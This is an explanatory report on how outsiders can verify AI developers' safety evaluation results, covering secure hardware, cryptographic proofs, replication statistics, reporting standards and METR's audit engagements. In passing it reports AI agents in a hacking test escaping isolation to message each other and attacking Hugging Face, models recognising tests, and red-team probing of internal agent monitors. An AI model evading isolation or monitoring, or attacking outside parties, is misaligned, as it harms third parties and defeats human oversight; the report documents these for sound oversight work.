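Newer GPUs have this protection built in and have removed most of the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that it reduced the output of a well-configured system by about 1% to 3%, even for a model with 229 billion parameters. With standard software settings, the loss was 30% to 40%. Both work for the company Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed on a single machine, not whether the protection withstands attack. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a clear delay for users on an older chip and recommends measuring the slowdown for each model instead of assuming a fixed figure.

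Anyone relying on a signed result has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have found several ways to attack such systems. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from different manufacturers, so that people can choose which signature to believe. This makes a false result less likely, but a flaw in any one of the systems could expose the developer's model.

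### Cryptographic proofs

With a cryptographic proof, an auditor doesn't need to trust a manufacturer. The developer publishes a commitment to its model's weights, which works like a fingerprint, and runs the test. It then produces a mathematical proof that a model with those weights gave those answers. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the weights stay hidden. South, Camuto and colleagues proposed using such proofs to show that a private model had achieved a stated score on public questions (*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, 2024).

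The system in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it. For a model with 32 billion parameters and a request of 4,096 tokens, the proof took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost about 6.4 cents. A jailbreak test that tries each of 3,000 prompts ten times would need 30,000 proofs. If every request were 4,096 tokens long, the proofs would take one GPU 32 days, or 32 GPUs one day, and cost about $1,900, which a large developer could easily afford.

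But leading models are probably much larger, and tests of agents are much longer. METR allowed one model 32 million tokens per attempt, while the longest sequence Solberg tested had 16,384. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a private model's weights, so the jailbreak test alone could expose the weights. The system is meant for models whose weights are already public.

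Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a system that keeps the weights hidden. FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times the work of running the model normally, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Solberg, who has a rival system, reports that FlashProve has proved answers from a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 16 billion are active for any one token. By default, each proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens and checks only the token that follows. FlashProve can check every token of a reply, but by a looser standard, and it can't detect when someone has cut a reply short.

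Faster methods provide weaker proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a model's entire calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an earlier system took 388 seconds to prove an answer from a model with 7 billion parameters. The newer method then reveals only the values along a path through the network, so each check covers only a sample of the calculation.

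Sable and FlashProve also replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because the usual kind can give slightly different results on different hardware. In one test, the whole-number model in Sable chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. On two standard benchmarks, the whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. The proof applies only to the whole-number version, so a developer that releases the original has to show separately that the two behave alike on the safety test.

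### What a proved score leaves open

Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs can both establish that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, but the test itself may still have been bad. If the developer gave the model too little computing power or used a scorer that missed harmful answers, either method will confirm a misleading score.

The developer may also have tried other versions of the model on ordinary computers and taken only the best one to the secure hardware. The public log would not include the others, so an auditor would still need the developer's run list and computing records.

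Some tests also depend on events outside the protected calculation, such as web searches the model makes during a task or grades people give its answers. The hardware can sign a grade it receives, but the signature doesn't show whether the grader read the answer, so the auditor still needs the grader's notes and a record of any changes to the grade.

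## Recomputing and repeating the experiment

Once an auditor has records it can trust, it can check a result by producing it again. Suppose a developer tries 400 jailbreak prompts on a model and reports 12 failures, meaning harmful answers. An auditor can check that figure in three ways:

| Check | What the auditor does | Faults it can catch | Faults it must miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Repeats the developer's analysis on the developer's data | Miscounts, coding errors, undisclosed exclusions | Anything already wrong in the data, such as scores from a lenient grader |
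| Rerun | Runs the same test again on the same model | A lucky result, altered transcripts, settings that differ from the report | Weaknesses of the test itself, such as poor elicitation |
| Replication | Tests the same claim with new prompts, tools or people | A result that depends on one set of prompts or one scoring method | Blind spots that both teams share |

Recomputing the results of Anthropic's staff survey from the questionnaires and messages would have exposed the miscounted answer, but surveying the staff again would not have, because a new total doesn't show how someone counted the old answers. None of the three checks can reveal an experiment that the developer left out of its report.

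*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls recomputation "reproducibility" and adds a fourth check, robustness, in which outsiders apply a different but reasonable analysis to the same data. METR checked the robustness of its own results when it recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon without the public tasks. The guidelines report that reproducibility, robustness and replicability are almost uncorrelated across studies, so a result that passes one check may well fail another.

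### How often published results survive a check

The guidelines cite figures from the social sciences as evidence, where researchers have repeated far more studies than in AI safety. Most of the figures come from four papers that *Nature* published on 1 April 2026.

According to the guidelines, only about half of published claims replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers with new evidence. It found a statistically significant result in the same direction for 55.1% of the claims, or 49.3% of the papers when each paper counts once. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Small samples in the replications don't explain these results, since the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

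The reanalysis figure of about one third comes from *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2026). At least five analysts independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses closely matched the original estimate, but 74% reached the same conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

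The guidelines also put the share of articles with non-trivial coding errors at about a quarter, even in fields that require authors to share data and code. They cite *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026), which examined 110 articles. The figure, which excludes minor problems such as missing software packages, appears in the abstract of an earlier version, *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*. Yet more than 85% of the published claims were computationally reproducible. Both findings can hold because rerunning faulty code gives the same faulty answer, so an auditor has to read the analysis code as well as run it.

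Recomputation is also much more likely to succeed when the code is available. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 papers and could get it from the original researchers for only 24%. They assessed 143 papers, including some for which they rebuilt the data from its original sources, and reproduced 73.5% at least approximately. The accepted manuscript, whose totals differ slightly, reports rates of 88.1% with both data and code, 72.9% with data alone, and 38.1% when analysts had to rebuild the data. A written description of a developer's method is therefore much less useful to an auditor than the files.

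The guidelines overstate the evidence by citing Miske and colleagues as proof that data-sharing rules make results more reproducible. That study found higher reproducibility in journals with such rules, but it did not assign the rules at random. Results in economics and political science were also more reproducible than those in other fields, so the rules may not account for the whole difference.

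The replication study's failure rate of one half may not apply to AI safety results. The study covered only positive findings, which journals favour, so some of them were lucky and likely to shrink on a second try. Safety teams, by contrast, often hope to report that they found no danger. In Brodeur and colleagues' reanalyses, 89% of the non-significant estimates stayed non-significant, while 72% of the significant ones stayed significant. But a null result can also be repeated because a weak test tends to keep finding nothing. If two trials each have a 20% chance of detecting a real danger, both will miss it 64% of the time, and the second will appear to confirm the first. A replication of a reassuring null result should therefore be larger than the original.

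### Obstacles in AI

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so an honest rerun will rarely match the original exactly. If the true failure rate is 3%, a test of 400 runs will usually produce between 6 and 19 failures. Developers can remove most of the randomness, but not always all of it, by lowering a setting called temperature to zero. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports that a model at temperature zero still changed its verdict on 3 of 110 programs when it read them repeatedly. Zero may also be the wrong setting for a safety test if customers use the model at a higher temperature. Recomputing a result from the saved scores and code doesn't involve running the model again, so it should give the published number.

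A company may also change a model or retire it within months, but it can keep the weights, test software and instructions for an agreed period so that an auditor can still rerun the test. Tests that use the internet also need a fixed set of web pages, because live pages change. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran one evaluation on a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents so that others could repeat it.

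Private test questions make an experiment harder to repeat, because outsiders who can't see them have to write their own. If they get a different score, they can't tell whether the original score was wrong or their questions differed in difficulty. An auditor who sees the questions under a confidentiality agreement can avoid this problem. This also works for dangerous content, at least where a suitable expert can look at it safely. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that a developer leave hazardous details out of its public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body.

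The time and money required depend on which check the auditor chooses. Brodeur and colleagues' teams spent an average of 13 working days on each article, though this varied a great deal. Rerunning 400 short jailbreak prompts takes little time or money for anyone with access to the model. Repeating Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial would mean recruiting another 153 people for eight weeks. For a trial like that, the auditor will usually have to recompute the results, inspect the records and leave replication to someone with a larger budget.

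### Twelve failures or twenty-four

An auditor reruns the developer's jailbreak test and finds 24 failures in 400 runs, where the developer reported 12. The failure rate has doubled from 3% to 6%. To see whether chance could explain this, divide the difference by its standard error, using the combined rate of 36 in 800, or 4.5%:

z = (0.06 − 0.03) / √(0.045 × 0.955 × (1/400 + 1/400)) ≈ 2.05

If the true rate was the same both times, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time (p ≈ 0.04). The usual threshold is 0.05, so many people would call this a failed rerun.

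When a statistical test flags a rerun as worse than the developer's reported result, that is weak evidence that the developer did anything wrong. For example, an auditor might rerun 100 such results, of which 90 are sound and ten have a true failure rate of 6% instead of the reported 3%. The test would flag about five of the ten faulty results and four or five of the sound ones, so nearly half of the flagged results would be false alarms. Reruns can also be expected to look worse even when the developer was honest, because developers publish reassuring results when models pass their tests, and some of those models passed by luck.

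But the safety claim may have to change even if nobody finds a fault. Suppose the developer had claimed, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below 5%. The 12 failures in its own runs put the upper limit at about 4.8%, which supports the claim. But combining both sets of runs raises the limit to 5.9%, and the auditor's runs alone put it at 8.3%. The developer should withdraw the claim until it has better evidence. If it had claimed only that the rate was below 10%, the claim would still hold, although the auditor should still look into why the two sets of results differ.

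The easiest part to check is the configuration, which includes the model's fingerprint, its instructions and filters, and the number of attempts per prompt. Then the auditor can score the developer's old transcripts with its own grader. If that grader finds 23 failures where the developer counted 12, the two graders classify harm differently and the model probably behaved the same way both times. If it also finds 12, the difference comes from the runs.

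Comparing results prompt by prompt can reveal much more than comparing totals. Suppose both teams used the same 400 prompts. If all 12 of the developer's failures are among the auditor's 24, then 12 prompts changed from safe to harmful and none changed the other way. Chance would produce a split this one-sided about once in 2,000 tries, so something about the test or the model has almost certainly changed. If only two failures overlap, 22 prompts changed from safe to harmful and ten changed the other way, which chance could much more easily explain (p ≈ 0.05).

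If the records don't settle the matter, the two teams can agree on a configuration and run the test again. They would need about 1,000 runs under each set of conditions for a 90% chance of telling a 3% failure rate from a 6% one. They should write down beforehand how they will judge the outcome, because the conclusion can depend on the method. An exact test on the original figures gives p ≈ 0.06 instead of 0.04, so an auditor who wanted to avoid a dispute could choose the exact test and report no significant difference. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 published measures of success to their replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on the measure.

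The standard for a match also has to depend on whether the check recomputes a figure or repeats the experiment. Miske and colleagues decided in advance to count a recomputed figure as approximately right if it was within 15% of the original. A rerun of the jailbreak test would have to produce between 11 and 13 failures to meet that standard, and about two thirds of reruns done honestly would fall outside that range.

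### What a report has to contain

Nobody can repeat a test without knowing what the developer did. Several groups have proposed standards for reporting this, and they ask for rather different things:

| Standard | What it covers | What it asks for | What outsiders do |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Scoring, model version, elicitation, uncertainty, human comparison | Confirm details too dangerous to publish |
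| Audit cards | Audits of AI models | Who the auditors were, who chose and paid them, and their access | Review the audit, if anyone does |
| Evaluation cards | Published benchmark scores | Settings for each run and who reported the score | Compare scores from different sources |
| 2026 trial guidelines | Randomised trials with people | Disclosure, then shared data and code | Verify the materials, then repeat the work |

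STREAM asks for the most detail about a single test. Besides the items in the table, a developer has to say what result would have changed its conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed. Detail also matters when a developer modifies a published test. For its o3 report, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but anyone comparing the score with other published scores would need to know exactly what had changed. STREAM acknowledges that even a very detailed report may not let outsiders replicate every result, because the model, software or questions may be private.

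Audit cards describe the people and conditions behind a result. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale of 0 to 2 for how fully they covered each subject. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 for how they were selected and paid. The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report could get full marks on the subject of review by explaining that nobody had reviewed it.

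Evaluation cards combine information that is already public and flag what is missing. Reuel and colleagues examined about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of those differences probably come from different settings, but readers can't check this when the settings are missing.

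Of the four, only the trial guidelines grade how far outsiders have checked a study. At level 1, researchers disclose what they did. At level 2, they share the materials. At level 3, an independent party confirms that the materials are complete, that the code produces the reported output, and that any pre-registration predates the data. Level 4 covers recomputation, alternative analyses and replication by outsiders. A developer could follow STREAM perfectly and stay at level 1, because it could describe its test in full without sharing the materials others need to check it.

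The standards complement each other fairly well. An AI developer could use STREAM to describe a benchmark and an audit card to describe the people who checked it. The guidelines concern trials with human participants, but their levels would also work for a benchmark. The guidelines' developers warn that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

### A proposal for NeurIPS

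Vishwarupe and colleagues at the University of Oxford want NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to require disclosure before publishing certain safety claims, rather than rely on voluntary standards. They argue that standards in AI research are weaker for high-stakes safety claims than for routine work, when they should be stronger. A paper about an ordinary image classifier usually comes with code and a fixed test set, while a claim that a powerful model is safe to release may come with little more than a summary.

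Under the proposal, authors would list every claim that a leading model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately protected. For each one they would state which version they tested, in what conditions and with what uncertainty. They would then assign the claim to one of three tiers:

- Public: the authors release the prompts, code and scoring rules, and the claim can carry full weight.
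- Controlled: a confidential panel sees the materials, and the claim carries strong but qualified weight.
- Restricted: no outsider can see the materials, and the authors may mention the claim only as context. They may not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

The conference would begin with a checklist in the first year. In the second it would try out a panel of five to seven people on at most five papers, and in the third it would add public labels and penalties for authors who broke the rules.

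One of the five objections Vishwarupe and colleagues answer is that some tests are too dangerous to publish. They reply that the controlled tier exists for those tests, as confidential review does in medicine and defence. This is a good answer for most tests, but it is less satisfactory for a test so hazardous that not even a panel can see it, because the developer would get no credit for what may be its most important work. Still, readers would have no way to judge the result, and classifying the test as restricted makes that clear.

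The second objection is that AI companies don't need a conference's approval. The proposal's answer is that they submit their best technical work because peer review gives it a legitimacy that self-published work lacks. That may be true of research papers, but developers mostly justify their releases in system cards and risk reports, which they publish themselves. The NeurIPS rule would not apply to those documents unless regulators or customers began to demand the same standard.

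Strict rules might also drive companies away from the conference. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies already share some material confidentially, and that a company that can't satisfy even a private panel has revealed something about its claim. This underrates the risk, because a company that stays away reveals nothing and can still publish the claim on its website without the checklist.

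Critics could also say that repeating a laboratory test shows little about how a model behaves in real use. The proposal concedes this and relies on the scope statement to make the limits clear. The last objection is that the panel could leak secrets or grow too close to the companies. Its members would therefore serve fixed terms, leave a record whenever they opened a file, and stand aside from cases involving anyone they had worked with in the past five years. Because the field has few qualified experts, that last rule could leave some papers without a panel.

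The labels are also a weakness. "Publicly Reproducible" would mean that the authors had released enough for someone to rerun the test, not that anyone had done so. "Confidentially Reviewed" would mean that a panel had examined the materials and judged them adequate. Neither requires a new run, so a paper could earn either label even if its result was due to chance. The labels correspond roughly to levels 2 and 3 of the trial guidelines, but a reader could easily mistake them for level 4.

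### Using AI to check the work

AI models can read code and transcripts much faster than people can, which could make thorough checking affordable. Dong measured how well this works with CrossAudit, a system that combines checks written in ordinary code with an AI auditor. The auditor must normally come from a different company than the model that did the work. Dong pre-registered all the studies that called on AI models, but added some of the analyses later.

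For the first study, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short programs. Dong kept 110 that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and 150 that passed both. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra then looked for faults without seeing the hidden tests. In one reading, it flagged 10.7% of the faulty programs. When a flag in any of eight readings counted, it flagged 30.0% of the faulty programs and 16.0% of the correct ones. Two AI raters later judged that many of the faults missed by several auditors involved behaviour the instructions never specified, so some of the misses are excusable.

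Suppose 50 out of 1,000 analysis programs have a fault of this kind. At these rates, eight readings would flag 15 of the 50 and about 152 sound programs, so only one flag in eleven would point to a real fault. A clean verdict would lower the chance of a fault only from 5% to about 4.2%. Dong's faulty programs were harder than average to catch, because programs with easy faults had already failed the visible tests, but an auditor of a careful developer would also see mostly the harder faults.

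The AI did much better at spotting invented results. Dong prepared 49 reports whose numbers disagreed with the results file or run log, and 25 whose wrong numbers matched both. The automatic checks caught all 49 inconsistent reports but none of the other 25. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason in 21 cases. On datasets with planted faults, the automatic check found 92 of 140, the AI found 65, and together they found 112, while flagging 2.9% of the clean datasets.

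Small changes in the auditor's instructions greatly changed its error rates. For scientific code, Dong first gave the auditor a whole research problem and asked it to assess a program that solved one step. The auditor flagged 87.7% of the faulty programs but also 68.7% of the correct ones, sometimes because they did not solve the entire problem. When the instructions focused on the single step, those figures fell to 72.8% and 36.0%. Readers can therefore learn very little from a developer's report that "an AI reviewer found no serious errors" unless it also gives the reviewer's instructions and error rates.

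A developer might naturally use its own model as the reviewer, but outsiders may well distrust the result, because the company trained the model and writes its instructions, and the model may share the weaknesses of the system that did the work. Dong's evidence on this is suggestive but mixed. An Anthropic model had written the short programs, and a stronger Anthropic model raised criticisms it rated serious enough to block on only 3.6% of the faulty ones, against 30.0% for the OpenAI model. But it was also more reluctant to block correct programs, and it ran at temperature zero while the OpenAI model did not. The Anthropic reviewer noticed many problems but rated few of them as serious. When Dong counted every criticism, however minor, it had criticised 59.1% of the faulty programs, against 34.5% for the OpenAI model, though it also criticised more of the correct ones.

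This could be favouritism, a different standard for what counts as serious, or an effect of the settings. A better experiment would have models from two companies each review both companies' work under identical settings. If each model judged its own company's work more leniently than the other model did, favouritism would be the most likely explanation.

A developer may not want to send confidential code to a competitor, which makes it hard to require a reviewer from another company. An auditor could avoid this problem by running a model with downloadable weights on the developer's premises. The auditor should also insert known errors into the material to measure how many the model catches, and have a person read what it flags. When Dong read every flag on the supposedly clean reports and datasets, some pointed to real mistakes accidentally introduced during their preparation.

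## What access and independence an auditor needs

An auditor needs the data to recompute a result and the run list to look for missing runs, and the developer holds both. The audit can therefore confirm only what the developer's agreed level of access allows. The audit's credibility also depends on what the developer can do if it dislikes the findings.

### The argument for access

The case for giving auditors access to non-public records has three premises and a conclusion:

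1. A report can mislead through what it leaves out, even if every sentence in it is true.
2. An omission shows only when someone compares the report with the full record of what the developer did.
3. The developer controls that record.
4. Therefore, an auditor who sees only what the developer selects cannot confirm that a result has integrity.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a mild example of the first premise. In the public version, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version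 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close that estimate was to two.

The second premise is too strong. Outsiders sometimes discover an omission without the record, because a lawsuit brings out internal documents or two published accounts disagree. But the absence of such clues doesn't show that a report is complete, so the premise holds only for an auditor who wants to confirm integrity rather than just catch a breach.

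The auditor does not have to read everything, as long as it chooses what to read. Suppose a developer ran 20 tests of one safeguard and left the worst result out of its report. If the developer picks ten tests for the auditor to inspect, it can avoid the omitted test. If the auditor picks ten at random from a complete list, it has a 50% chance of finding the omitted test.

The third premise also has exceptions, because outsiders sometimes have evidence or can gather it themselves. Active Site ran the laboratory trial of chatbots and novices, so it had the data. Cloud providers have their own billing records, and anyone can test a model after its release. For most tests before release, though, only the developer has the transcripts.

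Penalties and auditor access work better together than either does alone. Some people who accept all three premises still think heavy penalties could replace access, since tax authorities closely examine only a small share of returns. But whether a penalty deters a company depends on its size and on the chance of getting caught. If a bad result would delay a release at a cost of $20 million, and the fine for hiding it is $100 million, the fine deters a company that cares only about money if the chance of getting caught is above 20%. The chance may be much lower than that when nobody outside the company can see the record, and audits raise it. Penalties also do little about faults that nobody at the company has noticed, such as logging software that discards the longest conversations.

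Whistleblowers are a more promising substitute because employees can already see the record. If ten people know about a hidden result and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 65%. But this assumes they decide independently, and a shared fear of losing their jobs could keep all ten quiet.

### Staff who talk to auditors

OpenAI's employees had reason to consider that risk after the company dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in the autumn of 2026. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) covered the dismissals on 2 October and mentioned reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI commented publicly a week later, after the three had posted a letter to the company's safety oversight groups.

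OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason for the firings. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that an investigation found the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored and, according to the letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

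Public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint, since permission to talk to an auditor does not necessarily cover everything a researcher might share. But OpenAI has not said what information the researchers shared or which rule they broke, and Korbak says it gave no further details privately either.

The effect on other staff is much the same whatever the answer. When an auditor asks an engineer about unreported runs, the engineer now has to guess whether a full reply could lead to dismissal. The three researchers said they feared that communications about their case had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. An auditor who relies on interviews has to allow for this, because "I don't know of any other runs" is weaker evidence from someone who is afraid to say otherwise.

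A written agreement made before the audit could remove much of the guesswork by stating what staff may discuss and through which channels. It would also let the auditor choose whom to interview and require the company to tell the auditor if it disciplines anyone for talking to them. Anthropic and METR had part of this for METR's review of the February risk report, when a small METR team could discuss the unpublished material with Anthropic's staff in a joint Slack channel. A shared channel makes it clear that a conversation is authorised, but it is a poor place to report that a colleague deleted something, so staff also need a private way to reach the auditor.

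### Testing, reviewing and moving in

Outside assessments differ in how closely the auditor can examine the developer's own experiment. In independent testing, outsiders run their own tests on the model. METR lists 15 such evaluations since 2023 and describes 12 of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three had no company involvement, and all tested Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Independent tests can show that a developer's conclusion is wrong, but they reveal almost nothing about how the developer reached it.

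A methodology review, such as the one OpenAI commissioned for gpt-oss, examines the developer's experiment directly. Unlike testers of the finished model, reviewers can spot a bad design while there is still time to change it. But they usually work from documents the developer has chosen, and they may never see the data from the final run.

Embedded evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes people with access comparable to an employee's, who can watch models develop during training, follow the company's decisions and talk to its staff. For a safety experiment, the main benefit is that they can see the plan and note a bad first run when it happens, while an auditor who arrives a month later has to reconstruct this from logs.

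Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the final version of a model, shortly before release, miss dangers that arise earlier. Its main example is the July 2026 incident that METR investigated. During a test of hacking ability at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents meant to be isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Testing a finished model would not have caught this. Apollo also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models, and that models may recognise a test. The argument is good, though Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

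Insiders can attack a system as well as observe it. METR's *Updates* describes two exercises of this kind in 2026, each lasting three weeks. In one, a METR employee tested part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. In the other, a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. An auditor who relies on a company's logs would want to know whether agents could get past the software that produces them, which is hard to tell from the logs alone.

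An auditor with an employee's access may still not see everything, since most employees don't know about most of their company's experiments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

### Four levels of assurance

Because audits differ so much, "independently audited" on its own means little. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit can give. At lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about one system. At higher levels they take less for granted and examine the whole organisation. For a jailbreak test in which a developer reports 12 failures in 400 attempts, the levels would mean roughly this:

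| Level | Status in January 2026 | What an audit could establish about the test |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline for all leading AI | The 12 failures match the records the developer supplied, assuming those records are genuine and complete |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies | The result also fits other internal records and staff interviews, which show no unreported runs |
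| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | The result holds up even if the auditor doubts much of what the company says |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | The company has not hidden or faked anything that would change the conclusion |

At AAL-1, an auditor could easily pass a developer that ran twenty tests and published only the best result. At AAL-2, the auditor would have a reasonable chance of finding the other nineteen if staff had just failed to mention them, but a much smaller chance if several people had agreed to hide them. Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out that kind of deception.

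The levels also make it possible to match an audit to the stakes of a developer's claim. A developer claiming that its chatbot is slightly more polite than the previous version doesn't need AAL-2. For a claim that a model can't help build a biological weapon, even AAL-2 doesn't rule out the possibility that would worry people most. Brundage and colleagues recommend research and early trials to make the top two levels practical.

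An audit's conclusion can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. The finding from the jailbreak test, for example, would lapse if the developer introduced a new safety filter.

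### The terms companies have agreed to

METR took part in four large engagements in 2026, and the terms show how much the developer's control can vary:

| Engagement | What the outsiders saw | Limits on the work | What the developer could do to the published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February risk report | An unpublished supplement and answers to questions | One section of the report, with only summaries of some evidence | Redact it or veto publication |
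| Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Internal models, their written reasoning and company information | Risks from AI agents used inside the companies | Redact or anonymise information, or leave the project silently |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI | More than 1,000 unredacted transcripts | Six days on site, mostly on events from 7 to 13 July | Redact non-public information and suggest other edits |
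| Assessment of how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic | Internal data and about 15 interviews over eleven weeks | No hands-on use of unreleased models | Redact non-public information |

The first engagement was a pilot, and Anthropic did not use its veto or redact anything. METR was free to say throughout that it was carrying out the review, so a veto would have been conspicuous, which gave Anthropic a reason not to use it. METR still had to write the review knowing that Anthropic could block it.

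Vetoes can also distort the overall picture readers get from audits. Suppose companies commission 100 reviews, 30 are unfavourable, and the companies block half of those. Readers see 85 reviews, of which 15 (18%) are unfavourable, when the true share is 30%. Unpublished drug trials cause the same problem, but here the missing reports are audits meant to detect such omissions. METR said it wanted companies to be able to redact future reports but not block them.

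The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report could not block its publication, but any of them could have withdrawn without explanation before approving the use of its private information. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

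METR was unusually frank about its compromises. It flagged redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its judgement, including which redactions it resisted. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment. Omitting weak claims is normal, but METR may have applied a stricter standard to claims that would annoy a company than to claims that would please one, and readers can't check this without seeing what it cut.

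Wijk and colleagues' investigation at OpenAI did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, the quality of OpenAI's investigation or its plans to prevent a recurrence. OpenAI also published its own report, which the outside investigators had not seen beforehand or agreed to check. Readers of both reports could easily have assumed that one confirmed the other. The outside investigators also changed some of their report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They disclosed this, but readers cannot easily evaluate changes of emphasis without the earlier draft.

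In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees moved into its offices and received company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions but can demand some redactions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, shows how useful an audit can be when the auditor has deep access and the developer has no veto. METR read the private version of Anthropic's report and much other internal data, and Anthropic could not stop it from disagreeing in public. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

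In the other publication, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its redaction rights to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removal, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. Readers cannot tell whether the redacted evidence justifies this estimate, and METR acknowledged that they had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

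### Whether METR is independent

If readers have to rely on METR's judgement, it matters who METR is and what it needs from the companies. In its favour, METR takes no payment for its assessments and has published findings that the companies can't have welcomed, such as its conclusion that Anthropic's February evidence was inadequate. It also usually explains the terms it worked under, and is itself the source of much of the evidence against its independence.

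*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) responds to a promise by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to embed evaluators such as METR. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it lacks the distance, staff and authority for that role.

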